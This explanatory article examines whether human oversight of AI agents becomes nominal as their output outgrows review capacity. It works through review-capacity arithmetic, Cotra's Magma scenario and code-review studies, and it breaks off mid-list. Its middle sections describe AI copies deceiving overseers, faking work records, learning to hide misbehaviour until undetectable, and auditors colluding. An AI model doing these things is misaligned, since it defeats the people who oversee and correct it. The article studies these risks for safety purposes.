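# Whether human oversight becomes nominal when AI copies do most research and economic work

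## What it means for oversight to become nominal

Human oversight means that at least one person supervises an automated system, normally with the authority to influence what it does. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk, and the makers of AI chatbots routinely tell users to check the answers. All of this assumes that the people doing the checking can keep up. That becomes harder when AI systems do a large part of a company's research, engineering or business work, because they can produce work much faster than people can read it.

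Oversight is *effective* when the person in charge has the information, understanding, time and authority to change an outcome. It is *nominal* when a person formally approves or supervises the work but could not in practice detect a bad outcome or change it. Nominal oversight usually involves rubber-stamping, which means approving work without examining it enough to find a reason to refuse. This can happen even if the reviewer is honest and the AI has no bad motives. For example, a reviewer's formal role may stay the same while the amount of work to review grows eightfold.

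The AI systems in question are mostly *agents*, which are AI models connected to software tools so that they can work towards a goal. An agent makes a plan, takes an action such as editing a file or running a program, receives the result and repeats the process. An *AI copy* is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so a company with one competent agent can run a thousand as soon as it has the computing power. Agents that write software usually submit their work as *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a body of code. Someone normally reviews a pull request before accepting, or *merging*, it.

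### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and lists four conditions a person must meet to serve that purpose.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button on a factory robot gives causal power, but a broken one gives only a "pseudo-option", as does a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's objections. *Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* means that the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. A severely sleep-deprived operator lacks it, as does one whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions*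 means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects.

They define a person as effective if and only if all four conditions hold. They add that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that "effective" is shorthand for effective enough in the context. They don't specify how much is enough, so in practice whoever runs the system decides.

Past cases show how each condition can fail. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had excessive workloads, little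 training and no clear guidance, and some managers forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices, many staff passed the notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. Oversight failed in these cases even though none of the systems was cleverer than the people supervising it. The briefing presents the cases as illustrations and does not estimate how common such failures are.

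Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. On this account, a reviewer who passes a faulty change after ninety seconds, because they had no more time that day, lacked epistemic access. They were therefore not responsible for the miss, even though they signed the approval. M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a phrase Naito (2026) takes up in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that receive more AI-assisted submissions than they can examine.

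### The power to correct, in five steps

The four conditions describe the overseer. To see whether oversight works in a particular case, it helps to follow one fault from its appearance to its repair. Suppose an agent's pull request, already merged, makes a billing program charge some customers twice. The power to correct that fault has five steps:

1. **Notice.** Someone sees that charges are wrong, before the damage has spread too far.
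2. **Understand.** Someone traces the double charges to the change and works out how it caused them.
3. **Decide.** A person with the authority to choose picks a remedy on grounds they could defend.
4. **Stop.** They take the change out of service and keep other agents from building on it.
5. **Undo.** They refund the customers and repair the records, along with any later code that relied on the faulty change.

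Each step depends on some of Sterz's conditions more than others. Noticing and understanding depend mainly on epistemic access, deciding well on self-control and fitting intentions, and stopping and undoing on causal power. The steps are also similar to the AI Act's requirements for overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises these requirements: overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and reverse, override or disregard what the system produced.

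A formal approval shows only that somebody made a decision. It does not show whether that person would have noticed a fault or could have undone one. Law can only partly address this gap. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) says that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell whether to do so. The steps of oversight can also fail independently. For example, a team may notice and understand a fault within minutes but be unable to undo it because the agent has already sent the data to another organisation.

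### Too much output, or output too hard to understand

Noticing and understanding can fail for two different reasons. There may be too much output for the available people to examine, even though any of them could follow any single piece of it. Or people may be unable to follow the output however long they look. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls these failures "oversight saturation" and "oversight illegibility". Illegibility in this sense can arise without superhuman ideas. When several agents plan, pass tasks to one another and revise, the reasons for a decision are scattered across many records, and a reviewer who can read every entry may still be unable to reconstruct what happened.

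Research on *scalable oversight* studies how to use limited human judgement to supervise AI work that is too large or too difficult to check directly. Much of it focuses on difficulty. One standard definition, from Bowman and colleagues (2022), refers to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They know of no literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output.

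AI work will probably become too plentiful to review before it becomes incomprehensible to experts, because producing more of it requires only more copies of an existing model, while making it incomprehensible would require a more capable model or at least a tangle of interacting agents. A company with enough computers can add copies in an afternoon, but a competent reviewer takes years to train. Oversight can therefore become nominal even while experts can still understand each change.

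The causes compound. Work that is harder to understand takes longer to review, so it uses more of reviewers' capacity even when the number of changes stays the same. Reviewers may also get worse over time, through automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) and loss of skill.

### The arithmetic of review capacity

*Review capacity* is the amount of work that the available people can examine properly in a given time. Naito writes the condition for substantive review as

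V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L the reviewer time that one item needs, and C the reviewer time available. When the load V × L exceeds C, the share of the load that reviewers can cover properly is C / (V × L).

A reviewer who has 120 minutes a day and needs 12 minutes to examine each change can review ten changes a day. If agents raise output eightfold, from 10 changes a day to 80, reviewing them all would take 960 minutes. The reviewer could either spend 1.5 minutes on each change or fully review 12.5% of them and leave the rest unreviewed. If the changes also become harder to read and take twice as long to review, the fully reviewed share drops to 6.25%.

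These figures, including the eightfold jump, are illustrative, but real jumps happen. Naito reports that filings at the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Missed faults rise faster than coverage falls. If one change in twenty contains a fault and a full review catches four faults in five, a reviewer who checks all ten changes made in a day catches 0.4 faults on average and misses 0.1. At 80 changes a day, with ten picked at random for full review, the agents introduce four faults a day. The reviewer still catches 0.4, and 3.6 get through. Missed faults have increased 36-fold, while the number caught, which is what a manager sees, is unchanged. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe while undetected errors grow.

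Better AI may make fewer mistakes, but in this example the fault rate would have to fall from one change in 20 to one in 720 just to bring missed faults back to 0.1 a day. In Naito's less extreme example, applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half. An AI that reached one fault in 720 changes might well leave everyone better off under purely nominal oversight, but the people in charge would depend on that rate staying low and would have no good way of finding out if it rose.

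### Four ways to respond

With the reviewer's 120 minutes fixed, an organisation facing 80 changes a day has four options.

| Response | Changes accepted per day | Human time per change | Share with full human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold output back | 10 | 12 minutes | 100% |
| Skim everything | 80 | 1.5 minutes | 0% |
| Check a sample | 80 | 12 minutes for ten, none for seventy | 12.5% |
| Delegate checking to AI | 80 | 12 minutes for up to ten that the AI passes on | at most 12.5% |

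Holding output back is the only option that keeps full human review of everything the organisation accepts, but it gives up the speed that was the reason for using the agents. If the agents keep producing 80 changes a day, 70 join the queue every day, so the limit has to apply to the agents as well as the reviewer. Some institutions have accepted this loss of speed. Naito notes that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. For reviewers, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift.

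Skimming looks the most like real review, since a person still opens every change. The closest evidence of the harm it does comes from patent examination. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions gave them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

Checking a random sample can be a reasonable form of oversight, and the EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example rate. How well it works depends on how faults are distributed. If exactly one of the 80 changes is dangerous, a random sample of ten has a 12.5% chance of including it. If 20 of the 80 share the same flaw, the chance of including at least one is about 95%. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so sampling may suit their work better than the work of 80 different people. It is still unlikely to catch a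 single disastrous change. Reid and colleagues would send irreversible or unusual actions to people and leave the rest to automated rules, which helps to the extent that someone can tell in advance which actions are risky.

Delegating the checking to AI removes the time limit, and it may also remove most of the problem where a mechanical test can settle correctness. Naito excludes such fields from his argument. In other fields, he objects that the AI checker also makes errors, so someone has to check the checker, and a person who approves work because the checker passed it has certified work that no person reviewed. Reid and colleagues add that an AI evaluator can make the same mistakes as the agents it evaluates. A checker that catches half the faults is still worth having, but the human then relies on AI to know whether the work is sound.

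Hiring more reviewers would add to the fixed 120 minutes. Keeping up here would take seven more people, and another eightfold rise in load would take a further 56. In Naito's more general model, load eventually exceeds capacity if load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity by a constant amount. At 30% annual growth, doubling an otherwise flat capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the model uncalibrated and builds it for patent offices, courts and journals, where outsiders decide how much work arrives. A company running its own agents controls the inflow, so if review there becomes nominal, the company has let it happen, perhaps because its competitors were doing the same.

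### Oversight saturation

Saturation is hard to see from outside. Naito describes saturated institutions as carrying on as before, with reviewers still approving work and reporting the usual throughput. Reid and colleagues attribute the decline in oversight to agents that act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and each added agent widens the gap. Reviewers come to trust the output and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. Repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Some disengage altogether, and over time reviewers may lose the skills the job requires. All of this can be well under way before any failure gets through. Their account is an analytical framework built on earlier research and does not measure how often saturation occurs.

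A high approval rate does not show that oversight has become nominal, because careful reviewers also approve good work. Reid and colleagues propose planting known faults in the work awaiting approval and counting how many reviewers catch under a normal workload. They would also track how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they override the system. Reviewers should have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions, since they cannot meaningfully intervene otherwise. The framework also includes a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. When work exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

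## Cotra's scenario: copies of one AI run a company's research

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a hypothetical company that hands its research to many copies of one AI model and then loses track of what they are doing. The company, Magma, trains its model, Alex, to do whatever a scientist could do at a computer, including reading papers, writing code, using design software and training other AI models. Once Alex passes the company's safety tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet and assigns them research on products such as computer chips and robots.

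Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the essay to argue that such copies would probably end up seizing power from people. She also describes an earlier, less dramatic stage in which Magma's staff still give the instructions and score the results but no longer understand the work well enough to correct it. Their oversight is already nominal at that stage, and the reasons to expect this are separate from the reasons to expect a takeover.

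### Cotra's assumptions

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- *Racing forward.* AI companies keep trying to train the most powerful models they can. They do not pause before the models could defeat all of humanity, if the models were so inclined.
- *Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far.* This kind of training puts one large model through many sorts of work and rewards it according to people's judgements, along with automatic measures such as whether a program runs. Cotra assumes that larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce AI that advances science on its own, without a new training strategy.
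- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra thinks the assumption about training is plausible enough to examine closely. She says she adopts the other two to show what would happen without special precautions, not because she believes them.

She also says that the story is "not my mainline picture" of how such AI will arrive. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and years in which companies use and improve their models with no clear line between the two. In the story, Magma trains one general model from scratch and releases it into a world that AI has barely changed. She chose this version because it is easier to explain, and she thought the argument would carry over to more likely scenarios. She put the chance that AI would transform the world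 through an explosion in research within ten years of her writing at more than 5%. The scenario is a thought experiment about how control could weaken, not evidence of how likely that is.

### How the staff lose track

Copies of Alex work much faster than people. Cotra imagines one copy writing hundreds of lines of code, or reading thousands of pages, in a few minutes. She expects this speed because AI chips have a lot of computing power relative to their memory. By the estimates she uses, about ten of the leading chips of 2021 could match the computing power of a human brain, but storing a network with as much information as the brain's connections would take about 1,000. Those 1,000 chips would have about 100 times the brain's computing power, so the network could use each of its weights about 100 times as often per second as a brain uses each connection.

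People still review the results at human speed. If one copy wrote 300 lines of code in five minutes and a careful reviewer needed an hour to examine them, Magma would need twelve reviewers to keep up with that one copy.

Magma can run so many copies because training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training Alex took as much computation as running one copy for 100,000 years, and Magma's chips did the training in three months, the same chips could run 400,000 copies at once. Reviewing all their code at the rate above would take 4.8 million people. These numbers are invented, and real copies would spend much of their time reading and running experiments. Even if the copies wrote only a hundredth as much code, Magma would need 48,000 reviewers.

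The copies' research then leads to more copies. Better chip designs let Magma run more copies on the same budget, and profits from any product can buy more hardware. Research on AI itself makes each copy cheaper to run or better at its work. The larger workforce then does more research, and Cotra expects this loop to produce decades' worth of innovation in months.

Katja Grace doubts that the loop must be fast. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a critique of the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, she points out that technology already helps improve technology, and that such loops can run at very different speeds. To see what the speed depends on, suppose each round of research raises the number of copies by 20%, and the first round takes 30 days.

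- If every round requires the same amount of work, the larger workforce finishes the second round in 25 days and the third in about 21. On paper, infinitely many rounds would fit into 180 days. In practice, limits on electricity, factories and experiments would intervene.
- If each round requires 20% more work than the last, every round takes 30 days, and the number of copies grows about ninefold in a year.
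- If each round requires 40% more work than the last, the rounds take 30, 35 and 41 days, and growth keeps slowing down.

The difference between these cases matters a lot for how soon AI transforms the world, but less for human review. In the middle case, a team that could examine all of Magma's output at the start of a year could examine about a ninth of it at the end. Even in the slowest case, output doubles in the first five months, so review can fall behind without any explosion in research.

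Cotra compares Magma's researchers to a person from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. If the film lasted one year, each day of viewing would cover more than ten months of history. Much of it would also depend on ideas the viewer had never encountered. To understand what telegraph clerks were doing, the viewer would need some grasp of electricity, and by the time they had acquired it, the film would have moved on to radio. Reid and colleagues' saturation and illegibility both occur here, and saturation makes illegibility worse because the viewer never has time to learn.

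The film comparison leaves out some things that would help Magma. Magma could slow the copies down or, unlike someone watching a film, require an explanation before each major step. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra accepts that explanations would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a claim with little effort. She is much less hopeful about policy, economics and parts of biology, where even rigorous studies can support several conclusions and intelligent people often find bad arguments convincing. Magma could also give its staff better tools. Grace argues that an advanced AI should be compared with people who have the best AI tools of the time. Such people would follow far more of the copies' work, though they would need some way of knowing that the tools' summaries were right.

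Once Magma's staff cannot judge Alex's individual decisions, they have to score it on broad results. Cotra's examples are whether people seem better off and whether profits are rising. Staff can answer these questions long after they can no longer say how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter.

A company can have a serious fault while its profits look healthy. Cotra mentions a supply chain that becomes more efficient from day to day but less able to withstand a rare shortage. Profits would look good until the shortage came, and when they fell, the staff could not tell from the drop which of many millions of decisions was responsible. They would notice the fault late and struggle to understand it. They would still have the authority to choose a remedy, but little information to base the choice on.

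The scores also affect what the copies do next, because Magma keeps training Alex on the results of its work. If managers mistakenly reward low stocks of spare parts every quarter, training pushes all the copies towards keeping lower stocks.

Cotra describes the whole change as a *distribution shift*, meaning that a model must work in conditions that differ systematically from those of its training. An image-recognition model trained on clear, well-lit photographs, for example, may fail on dark or blurry ones. While Alex was in the laboratory, Magma's staff could inspect its actions closely, shut it down or return to an older version. After deployment, Alex is supervised much more loosely and acts directly on a world that it is also changing. Good test results from the laboratory are therefore limited evidence of how it will behave after deployment, and the staff who would have to detect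 a difference can no longer follow its work.

### Losing control without a hostile AI

None of these steps depends on Alex having bad motives. Even if training had made it completely honest and obedient, the copies would still produce more than the staff could read, and profits would hide faults that built up slowly. A design error would also be hard to undo after thousands of copies had built on it.

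In Cotra's argument, human control weakens before the takeover, which gives the copies the opportunity to seize power. A reader can therefore reject the takeover and still accept the steps leading up to it. Several people who commented on the essay online doubted the takeover. One thought that a model might learn early in training to make people happy and largely keep that aim. Another argued that Alex would find it much easier to seize control of its own rewards than to seize control of humanity. These objections concern what Alex would try to do, so they don't address the difficulty of overseeing so many copies working so fast.

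Cotra's takeover claim also involves deliberate concealment. She argues that human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the people giving the scores, so a capable model that understood its situation would learn to appear safe at all times and to deceive people where deception scored better. She calls this "playing the training game". Such a model might show the staff impressive but invented records of its work. If Magma caught a copy trying to escape control and penalised the attempt, Cotra expects that the model would learn to be patient and avoid any bad action that people could detect in time to punish.

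If Cotra is right, staff can miss a fault even when they have plenty of time to look. A run of clean safety tests might mean that Magma had removed the faults, or that the model had become better at hiding them.

### The comparison with large organisations

One objection is that executives and boards already direct thousands of people whose work they never read, and few people would call their control nominal. The head of a car company, for example, cannot check the engineers' calculations and relies heavily on profits, sales and complaints to judge their work.

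Grace uses a similar comparison against the takeover argument, restating it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals and can do things that no individual can, and it is hard to give them goals that fully match what people want. The restated argument suggests that corporations should already be on course to ruin the future, and she takes this as a sign that the original proves too much. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the governments of the United States and China are a better comparison because they are far more powerful than any company, and their record is less reassuring.

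Large organisations stay under control even though the people at the top read so little, because other people do the reading. In a company with 10,000 engineers and one manager for every ten people, each engineer has four levels of managers above them, and the nearest manager can usually follow the work. These people have different knowledge and interests, and their own reputations to protect. Each of them must obey the law and can report the others. One participant in the online debate over Grace's essay observed that large corporations find it very difficult to keep a massive conspiracy from leaking.

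At Magma, copies of Alex could fill all four levels. The engineer, the manager who checks the engineer and the auditor who checks the manager would then have the same weights, and therefore many of the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in five. If five people review every change and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss about three faults in every 10,000. Five copies with identical blind spots will miss 2,000, as many as one copy would. If only half of each copy's misses come from shared blind spots, the five will still miss about 1,000, and adding a hundred more copies would barely lower that number.

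The contrast between people and copies is a matter of degree. Separate people can all make the same mistake, and Cotra cites the many investors who underestimated the chance of a housing crash before the 2008 financial crisis. Copies can also become less alike if Magma trains them further for different fields. Shared weights also help the people in charge. Magma could correct a flaw in every copy almost at once, which no company can do with its staff, but only after someone has found the flaw.

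Stopping the work would also be harder than in an ordinary company. An executive who distrusts a department can bring in outsiders to examine it, or move its work elsewhere. If copies of Alex do nearly all of Magma's research, there may be nobody else who could take over. Cotra adds that shutting Alex down could harm Magma severely when competitors are close behind.

Another participant in the debate questioned whether losing direct control is so bad. People already deal with companies and states that sometimes outwit them, yet they live much better than in the Stone Age, when they had more direct control over their surroundings. This is a good reason not to treat every loss of detailed control as a harm. But modern institutions serve people partly because their members can disagree, resign and expose wrongdoing, and an organisation made of copies may lack those protections.

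Grace also gives a reason why a company like Magma might never delegate so much. People do not know how AI systems will behave in every case, so employers may prefer humans with AI tools for jobs in which trust matters. She allows that this preference may weaken where AI is much better at the job. Crude feedback, such as several years of rising profits, could weaken it further because it would look like a good reason to trust the copies.

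### AI systems that check one another

If copies of one model are poor checks on each other, Magma could use different models. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager when she wrote the essay, lists "AI checks and balances" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. The auditing models would earn rewards for different behaviour from the models they audit. For example, one model might earn rewards for answers that people rate highly, and another for showing convincingly that a highly rated answer is misleading.

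Karnofsky's main example is computer security. A model with goals of its own might find a weakness in a system and do best by keeping it secret until it became useful. A model rewarded only for finding and repairing weaknesses, however, would gain much more by revealing it. It would have even less reason to keep the weakness secret if several such models competed to find weaknesses that the others had missed.

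Such auditors could solve much of the volume problem. Suppose the copies make a million changes a day and the auditors challenge one in a thousand. If a person needs 12 minutes to settle each challenge, 25 people working eight hours each could settle the day's 1,000 challenges. They could effectively oversee the disputed changes, but would depend entirely on the auditors for the other 999,000.

Karnofsky describes two ways the arrangement could fail. The AI systems might coordinate, so that auditors stay silent about the most important problems. He suggests making this harder by using a variety of models, including some less capable ones. The disputes might also become too difficult for people to settle. Karnofsky compares the human judge to an eight-year-old deciding whether one adult is right to accuse another of deceit, and he is unsure whether the child could find the truth.

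Models would need something like bad motives to coordinate against people, but even honest models can have disputes that are too difficult for people to judge. Two models might disagree about a chip design for reasons that none of the 25 reviewers could follow. Researchers have proposed breaking such disputes into claims simple enough for anyone to check. Cotra thought it unclear whether this could work for important questions. She knew of only one systematic experiment on debate, which used people in place of AI models. Its researchers concluded that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy. She and Karnofsky wrote before most of the evidence on how well AI reviewers perform was available.

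### Whether research can run without human evaluation

Some critics doubted that this kind of training could fully automate research. One machine-learning researcher who commented on the essay put the chance at approximately zero. Research includes judging whether new ideas are good as well as having them, so a system that proposes experiments but needs people to evaluate them is only a research assistant. The researcher argued that human feedback had worked on short tasks with frequent and accurate scores, whereas a research project may run for a very long time before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

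If this is right, research could go no faster than people could judge it, and they would keep real influence over its direction. But their evaluation may not be careful. A manager can approve a chip because it runs faster, without understanding how the copies designed it. Cotra expects Magma to score research partly on measures such as the efficiency of new chips, the performance of new models, whether experiments confirm a hypothesis, and how much money the copies earn each day. Wherever such a measure exists, research can continue with very little human judgement about the steps that led to the result.

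Other commenters thought the researcher was far too confident. One noted that a similar argument in 2017 would have ruled out many tasks that language models could do by 2022. Another pointed out that in fields such as mathematics, checking an answer may be much easier than finding it. In those fields, AI might do most of the work and people could still catch its errors. People are most at risk of losing that ability in fields where a result looks good at first and takes years to prove wrong.

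### The assumptions in late 2026

Cotra's assumption about training has gained the most support of her three. AI laboratories now report that their models write most of their code, and companies routinely let agents act on the internet. In 2022, one commenter found letting AI act this freely the least believable part of the story, because executives were so afraid of legal liability and bad publicity. But Cotra also assumed that the copies would advance science on their own, and the laboratories' models still work largely under human direction.

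The evidence on whether companies would race forward is mixed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd". Statements like his make it less plausible that companies would never consider stopping. They also fit Cotra's expectation that everyone would feel some pressure to keep up, even if many wanted to be more careful. She thought that companies and countries might coordinate, but only after much preparation and with wider agreement about the danger. It is unclear whether they would pause before their models could overpower humanity.

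Naive safety effort now looks like the least accurate of Cotra's three assumptions about the industry. In 2022, she already knew of researchers at AI companies who were developing training methods to prevent a takeover, and by 2026 the leaders in Axios' account were talking openly about losing control. She warned that the assumption could still hold in practice if the least cautious companies set the pace. Precautions against a takeover would make human review effective only if they also gave people more time or better means to examine the work.

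Cotra's simplified story, in which Magma releases its copies in a single deployment, has held up less well than the gradual transition she thought more likely. Companies have released one model after another and used earlier ones to help develop later ones, which has given their staff years to learn how the models fail. Cotra was not convinced that a slower transition would be much safer, and it also makes human review easier to lose by default. Magma had to decide to release its copies on a particular day, but a real company can give up detailed review without deciding to, by accepting slightly more work each month than its staff can read.

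## Code review when AI multiplies the code: one company and the public record

When AI multiplies the pull requests awaiting review, a company can let the queue grow, which slows development, or let reviewers approve more while reading less, which weakens the review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked one company month by month as its developers adopted AI and found some of both.

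### A company that set out to double its output

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company paid for commercial coding tools without limiting their use. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

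The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the share of pull requests the company labelled AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would give a misleading estimate of its effect, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues instead compare each developer's output after adoption with the same person's output before it. They then remove whatever change occurred in the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer's output rises by 40% after adoption while those colleagues' output rises by 10%. The estimated effect is 1.40 / 1.10, or about 27%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and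 a *staggered* one when people adopt at different times. In its simplest form, the model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + βAᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opens in month t, αᵢ is that developer's usual level, δₜ is anything that affects everyone in that month, and εᵢₜ is unexplained variation. Aᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, so adoption multiplies output by e^β on average.

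A fuller version also accounts for how much AI-written code the developer has accumulated. In this version, output jumps about 12% when a developer starts using AI and rises further with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output barely changed at the date of the announcement.

These estimates support a causal effect, but its size is uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and a productive developer accumulates more AI-written code simply by writing more. The method also assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues, which flat output before adoption makes plausible but does not prove. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%, and one of these estimates is not statistically significant. This uncertainty matters less for oversight than for a company deciding whether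 to buy the tools, because reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

Merged pull requests are also a poor measure of productivity, especially once they become a target. Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues conclude that developers were not gaming the measure, though they could not tell how much the additional code was worth.

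### How the company handled the extra reviews

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the typical pull request was longer. Humans reviewed a smaller share of the changes, and AI review overtook human review within months of the mandate.

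| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. Keeping the commented share at 39% would have required reviewers to comment on about 121, nearly twice as many.

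The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say, and reviewers already approved about half of all pull requests without comment before the surge. But if they had closely examined twice as many changes, they would probably have found more to comment on.

Delays show that human review held output back for a while. In 2025, the time within which 90% of pull requests were finished rose to a peak of about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through the slower queue of pull requests that received written human comments. Reviewers had not caught up on that queue, where the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Late in the study, the company also began sending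 pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

The decline was not concentrated on AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, and found that AI-labelled changes were about as likely to receive human review as the rest. After the mandate, AI-labelled changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) likewise finds that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both results count against the idea that reviewers trust AI and approve its code without scrutiny. When reviewers at this company reviewed AI-written changes, they gave them at least as much attention as other changes, but they had too many changes to review.

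### Whether faults got through

A fall in review would be harmless if the code no longer needed it. He and colleagues looked for signs of damage and found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers who made AI-labelled changes also showed no unusual need for repairs. They opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

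The share of pull requests that the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%. For every 100 opened in early 2025, about nine were not merged. A little over a year later, 310 were opened for every 100 before, and about 46 of those were not merged. Reviewers may have rejected some of these, which would mean that review still had force. Others may be drafts that their authors abandoned, which take little effort to produce with AI. The merge rate alone cannot show how many belong to each group.

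Reverts are better evidence, because a change that breaks the product for customers tends to be noticed even if nobody reviewed it. They also show that the company could still undo changes. But a revert happens only after someone has noticed a fault. A security hole that nobody has exploited, or a design that will make next year's work harder, can stay in the code without affecting the rate. The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises, because routine additions increase the total number of changes. Reverts per developer did rise. He and colleagues therefore say they cannot rule out harm to quality, including incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

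This was one company, and it was unusually keen on AI. It had generous tool budgets and many new repositories, where developers store each project's code. Adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. A bank with decades of old code might see a much smaller increase in new code and have less trouble reviewing it.

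### Review in public AI projects

As part of their proposal to audit whether AI researchers understand their own work, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

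Review held up fairly well by this measure. About 80% of merged changes without detected AI use had a human review, much as in early 2024. The rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. In June 2026, about 6,900 of the 9,700 merged changes with detected AI use had a formal human review. The other 29% did not, compared with 21% of changes without detected AI use.

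The pattern was very different for the 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues classed as bulk submitters, each of which had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter. Their share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of their changes that a human reviewed fell from about half to around 20%. Because the group is defined by volume alone, it may include conventional automation that makes simple, repetitive updates. About half of its changes also went unreviewed before agents arrived.

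Much of the decline in coverage also comes from the mix of projects. Across the three groups combined, human review covered about 76% of merged changes in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. But in the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, coverage was about 76% at the start and 78% at the end, even though they were merging roughly 50% more changes a month. Established projects seem to have kept up, at least in that someone still formally reviewed most of the changes.

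They may have reviewed it less closely. Human reviewers had left about four comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for AI changes and 46% for the others. The researchers regard this as a sign of reduced attention. Several features of the data make it a weak one:

- Comments fell almost as much on changes without detected AI use. That could reflect a general change in how people review code, or AI use that the study missed.
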